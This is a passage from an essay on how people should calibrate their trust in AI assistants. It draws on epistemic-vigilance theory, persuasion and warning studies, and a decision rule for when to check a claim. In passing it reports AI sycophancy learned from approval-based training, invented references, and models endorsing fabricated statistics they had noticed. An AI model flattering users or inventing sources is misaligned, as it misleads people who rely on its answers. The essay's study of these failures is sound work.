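Background knowledge also affects what people accept. Peters reports that Richter and colleagues repeated Gilbert's procedure in 2009 with claims such as "Soft soap is edible", and distraction did not lead people to accept the claims they had strong reason to think false. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, ran the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. When the claims were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse. When the claims were implausible, they more often mistook true ones for false.

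Gilbert's view still has defenders. Mandelbaum (2014) argues that belief formation is at first insensitive to what we already believe, so we generally believe what people say even when we know it is false. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* adds that people draw inferences from information they took in while distracted, as they would from any other belief. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) found that false information affected memory and judgement even without distraction. The strong claim that nobody can understand a sentence without believing it looks hard to maintain after the work of Hasson and Richter. A weaker claim survives, which is that people tend to accept plausible claims on subjects they know little about, especially when their attention is elsewhere. People ask AI assistants many questions under these conditions.

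The woman on warfarin cares whether ibuprofen is safe, so she should resemble Hasson's participants more than Gilbert's. But this helps her less than it seems to, because participants in the Hopi experiments saw the word FALSE on a screen, and the experimenters measured whether they remembered it. The assistant's false answers carry no such label, so she has to identify them herself.

### Honest speakers or vigilant hearers

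Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, doubts that vigilance achieves much even between humans. He draws on experiments showing that people are bad at telling lies from truths. One paper he cites tries to explain why they get only 54% right, when guessing would get about half. If hearers can't spot lies, he argues, their vigilance can't be what makes testimony reliable. It must be reliable mainly because speakers are usually honest.

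Sperber (2013) replies in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are largely honest because hearers would catch them if they were not.

Poor lie detection is weaker evidence against the vigilance account than it looks. Sperber and his colleagues had already conceded in 2010 that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when the liars are three years old. But a buyer who can't see that the seller is lying about the gearbox will still find out when it fails, and will tell his friends. A seller who expects this has a reason to be honest. The main thing missing from laboratory studies is this later discovery and its consequences for the liar. Still, it is hard to find evidence that separates the two views, since both predict that speakers are mostly honest and hearers mostly believe them.

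The disagreement matters more when the speaker is an AI. If Michaelian is right, hearers have been relying on a human disposition to honesty, which a language model has only to the extent that training instils it. On Sperber's view, hearers keep speakers honest by penalising falsehood, and something similar happens when developers train models on human ratings of answers. Raters who catch an error mark the answer down, and the model learns to avoid it. But if raters miss an error and like the answer, training rewards the model for giving it.

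### The argument that vigilance misfires with AI

Several writers think that vigilance, even if it works well enough between people, goes wrong with chatbots. Their argument has four steps.

1. People judge a speaker partly by cues such as fluency, confidence and goodwill.
2. In humans, reputation, interests and effort tie these cues to reliability.
3. Training an AI for users' approval produces the cues without the ties.
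4. Therefore, in an AI, the cues no longer indicate reliability.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, develops this into the hypothesis that an AI assistant's fluency, helpfulness and lack of personal stake in the answer make people less vigilant. Unlike the Greeks' wooden horse, the assistant hides nothing, because it really has these features. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" because they are genuine but don't carry the favourable information they would carry in a human.

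| Cue | What usually lies behind it in a person | What lies behind it in an assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent, organised prose | Knowledge of the subject and time spent thinking about it | Training to predict text, which works much the same for true and false answers |
| Confidence | A reputation that suffers if the speaker proves wrong | The usual manner of such answers in the training text, and raters' preferences |
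| Warmth and attention | Time and effort that the speaker could have spent elsewhere | Training on ratings, at almost no cost per answer |
| No apparent motive | A speaker with nothing to gain | A system with no interests, from a company that has some |

People already discount claims that take little effort to make, such as an advertiser's claim that his product is the best. Maynard thinks they fail to discount an AI assistant's answer, which also takes little effort to produce, because it looks as if it took work, it responds to the user's own question, and no one is visibly selling anything.

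Maynard suggests four ways in which AI assistants could weaken users' vigilance. Fluent text feels true. Warmth and apparent competence together make the assistant seem like a trustworthy expert. Users may ask the assistant to do the evaluating too, with questions such as "is this argument good?" And training for approval makes models sycophantic, meaning that they tend to tell users what they want to hear. He also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and are more confident that they would notice an error.

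All of this is a hypothesis, and Maynard says that nobody has tested it directly. He would not expect the effect when people have been explicitly warned, know that the decision is important, see the assistant make repeated errors, have expertise in the subject, or have other sources to compare. These exceptions cover a great deal of ordinary use, so the hypothesis applies mainly to casual questions on unfamiliar subjects where the assistant is the only source. It still applies to the woman on warfarin, because she doesn't know that the stakes are high.

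A 2020 book by Hugo Mercier, who worked with Sperber on the 2010 article, supports the other side with evidence that people are hard to fool. Propaganda, advertising and attempts at mass conversion have mostly failed, and people are sceptical of new claims that conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources. If vigilance has protected people through a century of advertising, it isn't obvious why it would fail against a chatbot.

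Kubsch replies that Mercier is right about human communication, but for a reason that doesn't extend to AI. A person who speaks confidently risks his reputation, has interests that others can weigh, and faces consequences over time if he turns out to be wrong. Training a model towards what readers prefer gives it the same confident manner without the accountability that made that manner informative. On this view, people's vigilance is as good as ever, but they are applying it to cues that have become meaningless.

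### How well the premises hold up

There is good evidence that people use such cues. Maynard cites research by Fazio and colleagues in which statements that were easy to process seemed truer, even to people who knew better. Liao and Sundar's finding about conversational chatbots also supports this. But people can revise their first impressions. Kubsch cites a 2007 study by Tenney and colleagues in which people preferred the more confident source until an error showed that its confidence was unwarranted, and then switched to the source whose confidence matched its accuracy. An assistant's user can do the same if she finds out about its errors.

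The apparent absence of a motive may also be a cue. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations. The students chose adults most often (35% of choices), followed by AI (28%), but they preferred AI for factual questions. Those who trusted other people less chose AI more often. The researchers suggest that these students see AI as more neutral or competent, but the study measured how much students trusted each adviser, not why. The finding is preliminary because the sample was small and consisted mostly of women from two degree programmes.

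In humans, cues such as fluency and confidence are linked to reliability, but only loosely. Sperber and colleagues note that people can make themselves look trustworthy when they aren't, as swindlers do. So the premise can only be that fluent, confident people are right more often than others, and humans and AI differ in degree in how well these cues indicate reliability.

A made-up example shows what a user loses when the tie breaks. Suppose a pharmacist is right 90 times in 100. She answers without hesitation in 80% of the cases where she is right and in 40% of the cases where she is wrong. That makes 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones without hesitation, and 18 right and 6 wrong with it. An unhesitating answer is therefore right about 95% of the time and a hesitant one only 75%, so a customer who hears her hesitate knows when to ask someone else. In general, a cue multiplies the odds that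 a claim is true by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

which here is 0.8/0.4, or 2. The odds rise from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. Now take an assistant that is also right 90 times in 100 but never hesitates. The ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they were.

If the argument works, it shows that the user can't tell from the assistant's manner which of its answers are wrong. It doesn't show that AI is unreliable or that trusting it is foolish, because she is still right nine times in ten if she believes everything this assistant tells her.

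Assistants produce one of these cues, fluency, almost equally for true and false claims. This has little to do with approval, because a model learns to write well from predicting text. Training on ratings has more effect on agreeableness. Maynard cites Sharma and colleagues, who found in 2024 that human raters, and the automated models that stand in for them during training, sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) goes further and calls the separation of fluency from truth a "structural inevitability" that results from the low cost of AI text and from training that puts plausibility before truth.

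Calling this inevitable seems too strong, because developers can also train models to hold back, and some have. In the audit by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 often declined to give a reference. Such a refusal, like the pharmacist's hesitation, is a cue with some connection to reliability, although the model still invented some of the references it did give.

### Developers have reputations

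Kubsch claims that with a chatbot "the source side of the evaluation has been emptied". Readers can ask who a human speaker is, what he stands to gain and what he got right before. With a language model, Kubsch thinks, they have only its manner of speaking to go on, and they imagine an expert from it. When the assistant uses jargon, someone who thinks of science as technical and settled imagines an authority, and someone with reason to resent scientists imagines a person to distrust, but neither has examined the claim itself.

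Users can exercise source vigilance by choosing an AI assistant based on its company's accountability and the model's published record, which are better evidence than a tone of voice. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have reputations they can damage, and competitors who would benefit if they did. Some courts have begun to hold organisations responsible for what their chatbots tell people. Named models also have published records that few human advisers can match. For example, Draelos and colleagues reported how often each chatbot's answers were unsafe, and nobody has a comparable figure for a particular pharmacist.

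Kubsch's wording is compatible with this. He says that the system stakes no reputation "on this claim in particular", which is true and matters. A pharmacist who gives a customer dangerous advice may lose that customer, or her licence. One bad answer among the enormous number that an assistant gives every day does its developer almost no harm unless it reaches a court or a newspaper. So reputation gives the developer a reason to keep the overall error rate down, but it gives the user very little information about the sentence in front of her. Published records have a similar weakness, because an audit covers certain tasks on certain versions, and the woman's assistant may have changed since.

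Developers want users to come back, so they have reason to make answers both accurate and pleasant, but a user can notice pleasantness much sooner than accuracy.

It is also unclear how people weigh an AI source when they do know its record. *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, by Yuan, Allott and Kissine, describes an experiment in which participants judge a general-knowledge statement, then see an AI and a human disagree about it. Some participants are told that the AI is more accurate, some that the human is, and some are told neither. If people use reliability sensibly, the label "AI" should make no difference once accuracy is equal. The researchers have completed the baseline test with 100 people but report no results for the main experiment.

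### What content vigilance can still catch

Even if the user can learn nothing from the AI's manner, she can still judge its claim. Kubsch thinks vigilance towards AI should focus on the claim, and shows how far this can go with the example of a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. A correct answer is that some of the energy turns into heat and sound as the ball deforms against the floor. A student who knows that energy is conserved will find that this fits, and will reject the answer that each bounce simply uses energy up. A third answer is that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises and so dissipates some of its energy. This is wrong, because the ball regains that energy on the way down, but it doesn't contradict anything an ordinary student has in mind. She may feel only that she can't quite place it, and the technical vocabulary can then lead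 her to dismiss that feeling.

For the woman on warfarin, "they're safe together" is an answer of the third kind. She knows ibuprofen as an ordinary over-the-counter painkiller, so the reassurance fits her beliefs better than the warning does, and content vigilance would lead her to favour the false claim.

In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge AI content of differing quality. Each of 99 Polish students read one of three dialogues, all written with GPT-4, in which an AI assistant gave advice about exercise and mental health. The first dialogue was accurate. The second, containing moderate pseudoscience, claimed that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The third, containing extreme pseudoscience, appealed to electromagnetic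 fields from contracting muscles and to "cellular memory purification". On a credibility scale from 1 to 7, the students gave the accurate dialogue an average of 5.3, the moderate pseudoscience 3.7 and the extreme pseudoscience 3.4.

So students noticed that something was wrong, though they didn't reliably distinguish the moderate version from the extreme one. The researchers also measured intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own views and sources may be mistaken. Humbler students gave the two pseudoscientific dialogues lower ratings (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but humility had almost no correlation with ratings of the accurate dialogue (−0.04). One would hope for this pattern in vigilant readers, who are more doubtful of bad claims but not of good ones.

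Knowing that the source was an AI seemed to make no difference to the students, who judged what the dialogue said rather than where it came from. About 62% of them said that the dialogue involved an AI, and their credibility ratings were practically the same as the other students'.

The result is encouraging, but only 33 students read each dialogue, and each condition used a single dialogue, so odd wording in any one of them could have affected the ratings. A direct comparison between the correlations for accurate and extreme content did not reach statistical significance (p = .074). A pooled analysis did find a difference, which Rządeczka and colleagues call suggestive rather than conclusive. Claims about cellular memory purification are also unusually easy to doubt, whereas a wrong dose or an invented co-author gives a reader no comparable reason for suspicion.

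### What happens when the AI argues

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 people in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, talked for about 15 minutes with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

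The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary members of the public. In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by more than three times as much as canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years.

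The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it lost its lead over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Because the limit changed speed and length together, the result can't prove that the claims themselves were responsible, but both findings are consistent with that explanation.

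Confident wording, by contrast, did not explain the advantage, since the AI used fewer intensifying words than the humans did. At least for persuasion of this sort, that counts against the idea that vigilance misfires mainly because the speaker sounds confident. People may still take a large amount of specific information as a sign of competence.

The participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the partner had "lied or made things up" (correlation 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. An automated system did the fact-checking, and any mistakes it made would push the correlation towards zero. People may also think that a partner was wrong without thinking that the partner lied. Even so, false claims persuaded people about as much as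 true ones did, which suggests that the participants were not screening out many of the false ones.

The AI may have worked through people's content vigilance, as Barbara did with Andy, rather than switching it off. A hearer checks a conclusion against the beliefs she has in mind, and after 37 claims that favour the conclusion, many of those beliefs have come from the persuader, so the conclusion fits them very well. When the claims are true, she is learning from an argument, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less so. When the claims are false, her check on the conclusion is only as good as her check on each premise, and she has a few seconds for each. Knowing more about the issue gave limited protection, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively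 little about it and 5.4 among those who knew more.

Speed could also leave people too little time to think of objections. If so, the researchers reasoned, the AI's effects should have faded faster than the humans' did, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade quickly. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

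Those later figures offer Mercier some support. Within a year, the effect of a fifteen-minute conversation with an AI more persuasive than any of the debaters was about two points, and the effect on donations had disappeared by the follow-up. But people talk to assistants repeatedly, and nobody has yet shown whether the effects of those conversations add up. The setting also differed from ordinary use, since someone who asks about ibuprofen isn't usually talking to a system instructed to change her mind. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well people screen an AI's claims than of how often assistants mislead them.

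### Asking an AI to do the checking

A user who can't check 37 claims might ask an AI to check them, or to read the sources and report which are sound. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models on such work in more than a million trials across three professional fields. The models had to weigh several conflicting sources, one of which supported its claim with fabricated statistics, such as an impossibly narrow margin of error. Models that reliably detected the fabrication when they saw it alone treated the same numbers as valid when combining sources. Some noted the problem in their reasoning but still endorsed the source.

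A summary can therefore pass on a bad source without the doubts a careful reader would have had, and the woman who reads only the summary never sees the numbers that might have made her suspicious. Kubsch's more general objection is that if the woman asks a second model to check the first, and a third to check the second, each check gives her another output to accept or reject. The objection holds against accepting the last answer blindly. It is less damaging if the second model has a good record at the specific task of catching errors and tends to miss different errors from the first, because its agreement is then evidence that she can weigh as she would a second pharmacist's.

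## What makes vigilance calibrated

Getting a second opinion from a pharmacist or another model takes time, so users have to choose which claims to check. Calibrated vigilance is scrutiny in proportion to how likely a claim is to be wrong, given the user's evidence, and how serious an error would be. Kubsch ties scrutiny only to how unreliable the claim is likely to be. The definition also needs the seriousness of the error, because a one-in-ten chance of being wrong is tolerable for an actor's age but alarming for a drug interaction.

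The closest older idea is appropriate reliance, from research on automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argue that people often rely on machines too much or too little, and that trust guides them when a system is too complex to understand fully. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* gives the example of a worker who overtrusts a warehouse robot by expecting it to avoid hitting him when it has no such safety feature. A colleague who keeps well away from a robot that does have the feature undertrusts it.

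Calibrated vigilance applies to single claims rather than to a whole system. The woman on warfarin might reasonably accept an assistant's account of what blood thinners do but look up the journal article it cites. Vigilance is also judged by how sensibly a person uses the evidence, rather than by whether their trust matches what the system can do. If the manual wrongly told the worker that the robot would stop for him, he trusts the robot beyond its abilities, but he has used his evidence sensibly.

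No fixed level of scepticism is calibrated. Kubsch describes a physicist who used AI to finish in two weeks a calculation that would have taken him months alone. The physicist checked the steps his expertise gave him reason to doubt and accepted the rest. These checks kept him from publishing the AI's errors without using up the time he had saved, as checking every step would have.

### Three answers about a bouncing ball

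Kubsch's example of the bouncing ball also shows when a claim needs careful checking. The student might hear the correct explanation (the ball's energy becomes heat and sound), a plainly wrong one (each bounce uses energy up) or a wrong one phrased in expert terms (gravity does negative work).

If she knows that energy is conserved, she can accept the correct answer and reject the plainly wrong one with almost no effort. The expert-sounding answer neither fits nor clashes with the everyday ideas about energy that her question brings to mind, so here she should stop, ignore the terminology, and work out what happens to the energy that gravity takes from the ball.

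If she does not know enough physics to get that far, the calibrated response, according to Kubsch, is to leave the question open and consult a textbook or a teacher.

Being calibrated is therefore different from being right. A student who accepts the correct answer because it sounds authoritative is right, but she will also accept the next answer that sounds authoritative. A student who refuses the correct answer until she has derived it herself makes the opposite mistake. A third student accepts the plainly wrong answer because she lacks knowledge and thinks energy simply gets used up.

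Kubsch's account works less well where errors are dangerous. He counts a reader as calibrated if she trusts a claim that her knowledge gives her no reason to doubt. The woman on warfarin would meet this standard by trusting the answer "they're safe together", because it fits everything she believes about ibuprofen. But she also knows that she is asking about a prescription drug and that assistants make mistakes. Given the harm an error could do, that is enough reason to check even an answer that seems plausible.

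### Better judgement or just stricter judgement

A user can make fewer errors of one kind by getting better at telling true claims from false ones, or simply by accepting less. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, separates the two. Sensitivity is how well she tells true claims from false ones. Her criterion is how much apparent reliability she demands before accepting a claim. The theory calls accepting a true claim a hit and, rather confusingly, accepting a false one a false alarm. If H is the share of true claims she accepts and F the share of false ones, then

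$$\text{sensitivity } d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means that she can't tell true from false at all, and a higher criterion means that she is stricter.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, of which 90 are true. At first the user accepts 90% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones, a d′ of about 1.3. Then she reads a warning and becomes stricter, accepting 75% and 27%. Her d′ is still about 1.3. The last row shows what would happen if she learned to spot more of the false claims without rejecting more true ones, which would raise her d′ to about 1.9. (The numbers are invented, and the table rounds them to whole claims.)

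| | True, accepted | True, rejected | False, accepted | False, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the warning | 81 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Stricter, no better at telling | 68 | 22 | 3 | 7 |
| Better at telling | 81 | 9 | 3 | 7 |

The stricter user avoids about two falsehoods but misses 13 truths. She does better only if believing a falsehood is about six times as bad as missing a truth.

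Some general warnings seem to have this effect. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, asked 1,012 US residents to rate 20 real headlines with real pictures and 20 false ones with AI-generated pictures. General tips, such as being sceptical and noticing how information makes you feel, lowered average belief in the false headlines from 4.35 to 3.84 on a 0-to-10 scale. They lowered belief in the real ones by almost as much, from 4.90 to 4.42. The median d′ was 0.30 with the tips and 0.25 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

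Other participants read tips specific to AI pictures, such as looking for garbled text and extra fingers. Their median d′ was still low at 0.40, but this was a significant improvement. Their belief in real headlines fell as much as it did with the general tips, so the specific tips made people more skeptical as well as improving their discernment.

*Bad News* is an online game that teaches people the tricks of misinformation by having them spread it. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of earlier studies in which, with two exceptions, players became more sceptical of all headlines without getting better at telling true from false. In one exception, the true headlines were already famous. The other, a study of 1,002 people in India, always used one set of headlines before the game and another after it. Seabrooke and colleagues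 repeated that study with 150 Indian participants, swapping the sets for half of them, and found no improvement and no significant increase in scepticism. A few later experiments have reported small improvements. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that because most of the news people see is true, a warning that makes them doubt everything probably does harm. A warning that makes people doubt everything an AI assistant says would probably do harm too, if the assistant is right nine times in ten.

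Warnings about AI can also lower people's trust in it without making its writing less influential. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, had people read a one-sided article on trickle-down economics that ChatGPT had mostly written. A passage explaining why AI gets things wrong lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but it didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. ChatGPT's own notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", had no significant effect on their trust or on the article's influence. In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims did reduce its influence.

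*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of changing how people rely on advice from GPT-4o: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. The 400 participants answered difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They then saw the advice, which might be good or bad, and answered again. The three measures generally made people follow less of the advice, whether it was good or bad. Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing which advice to follow, and only on the LSAT questions.

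*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) found that a general warning helped 419 participants detect invented content in AI answers without significantly lowering their ratings of genuine answers. But in a review of this research, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects overall. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising, though few studies have tried it.

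Researchers can miss all this if they measure only accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that overall accuracy was similar across different kinds of decision aid, but people who received recommendations demanded less evidence before deciding.

### When a check is worth its cost

So far the user has had to accept or reject each claim, but often she can check it first. Whether she should depends on four quantities:

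- p, the probability that the claim is true
- B, the gain from accepting it if it is true, which she loses by rejecting it
- L, the loss from accepting it if it is false
- c, the cost of a check that settles the matter

B, L and c have to be in the same unit, such as money or hours. If she accepts the claim, her expected loss is (1 − p)L, the chance that it is false times the harm it would then do. If she rejects it, her expected loss is pB. If she checks, she pays c and then makes the right choice. Checking beats accepting when c is less than (1 − p)L, and it beats rejecting when c is less than pB. She should therefore check when

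$$\frac{c}{B} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

and accept the claim if p is above this band or reject it if p is below.

If B = 10, L = 50 and c = 3, the band runs from 3/10 to 1 − 3/50, or from 0.30 to 0.94. A claim that is 90% likely to be true is still worth checking, because accepting it has an expected loss of 5, which is more than c. If a false claim would do a tenth of the harm, so that L = 5, the band shrinks to between 0.30 and 0.40. She should then accept the same claim without checking, at an expected loss of 0.5.

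Checking is not worthwhile at any probability if c exceeds BL/(B + L), which is about 8.3 in the first case and 3.3 in the second. She should then accept the claim if p is above L/(B + L), which is 0.83 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, and otherwise reject it.

The woman on warfarin might hear either of two answers, and she should treat them differently because the possible gains and losses from accepting them differ. Accepting "they're safe together" gives her some relief from back pain if the answer is true, but risks a serious bleed if it is false. If she accepts "don't combine them", she avoids the bleed if the answer is true and has a sore back for nothing if it is false.

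| Claim | B | L | c | Check if p is between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "They're safe together" | 10 | 50 | 3 | 0.30 and 0.94 |
| A claim with little to lose | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.30 and 0.40 |
| "Don't combine them" | 50 | 10 | 3 | 0.06 and 0.70 |

If the assistant is right 90% of the time on questions like hers, she should check the reassurance but can act on the warning straight away. If she based her trust only on the assistant's accuracy, she would treat the two answers alike.

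The rule also gives "in proportion" an exact meaning. When a claim is probably true, the most she should spend on a check is (1 − p)L, which doubles if either the chance of error or the harm doubles. Her behaviour changes more abruptly than this limit because she either checks or doesn't. Kubsch describes a similar pattern in people, where doubt comes in degrees but careful checking takes effort and starts only once doubt is strong enough.

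Doctors have used a rule of this form for decades. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient without testing, and the lower probability below which she should neither test nor treat. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to apply this approach to tuberculosis. When no further test is available, calculations based on the harms of the disease and the drugs put the threshold for treatment at about 2–3%, but most physicians say they wouldn't treat below 20–50%.

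One explanation is that doctors regret harm they cause by treating a patient more than harm they allow by not treating. That may be a bias, or the regret may be a real harm that the calculation leaves out. Users of AI face the same difficulty when they choose values for B and L. Someone who would bitterly regret following a chatbot's bad advice will want to do more checking than the physical harm alone would justify.

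### Checks that can be wrong

Few checks really settle the matter. Suppose a check confirms a true claim with probability s and exposes a false one with probability t. Someone who follows its verdict pays c, still misses some true claims, and still accepts some false ones, so her expected loss is

$$c + p(1-s)B + (1-p)(1-t)L$$

Comparing this with the losses from rejecting and accepting gives a new band:

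$$\frac{c + (1-t)L}{sB + (1-t)L} < p < \frac{tL - c}{tL + (1-s)B}$$

These are de Rooij and colleagues' formulas for an imperfect medical test, with the cost of the check added. If s and t are both 0.9, the first band narrows from 0.30–0.94 to about 0.57–0.91, mostly at the lower end. When a claim is probably false, she does better to reject it outright than to risk a check that lets one falsehood in ten through. When L is only 5, the band disappears, and no claim is worth checking in this way at this cost.

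Some popular checks are much worse than that. Asking the assistant whether it is sure takes almost no effort, but *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) notes that models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, which lowers s. Looking up only the journal and first author of a reference lowers t, because it misses invented co-authors. A check is also weaker if it tends to be wrong about the same claims as the assistant, as a web page might be if a similar model wrote it.

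### Where the user gets her probability

Users can apply the rule without a precise value for p, which matters because no one can look up the probability that a particular answer about a drug is true. With the first set of numbers, the advice is the same for every value of p from 0.30 to 0.94, and mistakes near the edges of that range do little harm. If p is really 0.95 and the user checks anyway, she accepts a loss of 3 to avoid an expected loss of 2.5. Being badly overconfident does more harm. If she thinks p is 0.95 and it is really 0.70, she accepts an expected loss of 15 that a check would have reduced to 3.

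A rough estimate of reliability is enough, and the type of question is a good place to start. Kubsch cites a test in which a leading model drafted research proposals without consulting the literature and fabricated 44.5% of the references. The doctors who worked with Draelos rated 5–13% of chatbots' medical answers unsafe. An unsafe answer isn't quite the same as a false one, but a user who has seen these figures could reasonably start with a probability near 0.5 that a bare reference is real and near 0.9 that ordinary medical information is correct.

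A calibrated user also adjusts her trust to the particular claim. A model that isn't searching the web has no information about events after its training text ends, so its claims about recent prices, laws and drug approvals deserve more doubt than its claims about facts that have been in textbooks for decades. Exact details deserve more doubt than the general statement they support, because there are more ways to get them wrong.

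A user's own knowledge helps her most in subjects she knows well. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* suggests that students catch obvious errors in familiar subjects but miss subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar subjects. It cites a study in which medical trainees were only 55% accurate at detecting AI hallucinations. So when a claim looks fine to her, she should become much more confident that it is true if it falls within her own field, but hardly more confident if it doesn't.

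It also matters whether she would notice an error. A spreadsheet formula that doesn't work usually fails in front of her, often before it has done much harm, so L is small. She also learns something about the assistant. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, models how people combine what they have heard about an assistant's reliability with what they have seen of it:

$$\text{estimated reliability} = \frac{\kappa\rho_0 + m}{\kappa + n}$$

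Here ρ₀ is the stated reliability, n is the number of answers whose truth the user has learned, m is how many of them were right, and κ is the weight she gives the stated reliability, measured in observed answers. If she has heard that an assistant is right 80% of the time, gives that statement the weight of 10 answers, and then sees 10 correct answers, her estimate rises to 90%. An error would lower her estimate, but the more evidence she already had, the smaller the drop would be.

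In Trattner's model, the user learns after every answer whether it was right. Outside the laboratory she often doesn't, and if she counts every answer that caused no visible trouble as correct, her estimate of the assistant's accuracy will rise whether or not it is accurate. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the result "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. A long run of satisfactory answers about drugs is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than a long run of working formulas.

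These signs are reasonable guides, but there is little evidence that people use them. Blanchard and colleagues found no study comparing how closely users examine answers in more and less error-prone categories. In Trattner's model, the chance that a user checks an answer depends on the assistant's perceived reliability, the effort of checking and the user's confidence in their own judgement. The model has no separate term for the consequences of an error.

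The user may not know L either, and that seems to me a more serious problem than not knowing p. The woman on warfarin thinks ibuprofen is harmless. She can still estimate L from the subject, since mistakes about medicines, money, law or electrical wiring can have serious consequences that a beginner won't foresee. If she assumes L is large for every question about a prescription drug, she will call the pharmacist before taking ibuprofen, though she will also make some unnecessary calls.

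### Judging by evidence or by results

Another objection is that vigilance should be judged by its results. A user who believes a dangerous falsehood gets hurt however well she reasoned, so perhaps she is calibrated only if she accepts true claims and rejects false ones.

Many experiments score people this way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the usual method, in which people answer a question, see the AI's advice and answer again. Someone who drops a right answer for the AI's wrong one over-relies on the AI, and someone who keeps a wrong answer despite the AI's right one wrongly relies on herself. The other two categories cover people who rightly switch to the AI's answer and people who rightly keep their own. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, the method can't show whether she relied on the AI.

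Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is a poor standard. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time at some task, and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the AI in the one case in 100,000 where it is wrong, her reliance counts as inappropriate under this standard. Or suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, following the AI counts as appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, even though the evidence was the same.

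They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when one should expect it to do better than oneself. That expectation can depend on the details of the case. For example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate, but experienced photographers override it in snow. Strategy-graded reliance is close to calibrated vigilance, but it leaves out the option of checking the AI's answer.

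One weakness of the evidence-based standard is that it can excuse ignorance. Someone who never learns anything about AI has few reasons to doubt it, and so might count as calibrated while believing almost everything. The checking rule limits this excuse. If a mistake could be serious and the leaflet is in the box, not having read it is a poor defence, because reading it takes almost no effort.

We can also learn a lot from results over many claims. If a user assigns a 90% probability to each of a hundred unrelated claims and only 60 turn out to be true, her estimates are badly off, even if each seemed reasonable. We should judge a single decision by the evidence she had or could easily have got, and her habits by their results over time.

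### Separating avoidable loss from bad luck

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to do this in experiments. They define a person's reliance level as the share of cases in which she goes with the AI when their answers differ. They then compare her score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. Even the ideal decision-maker gets some cases wrong, and nobody should blame the person for those errors.

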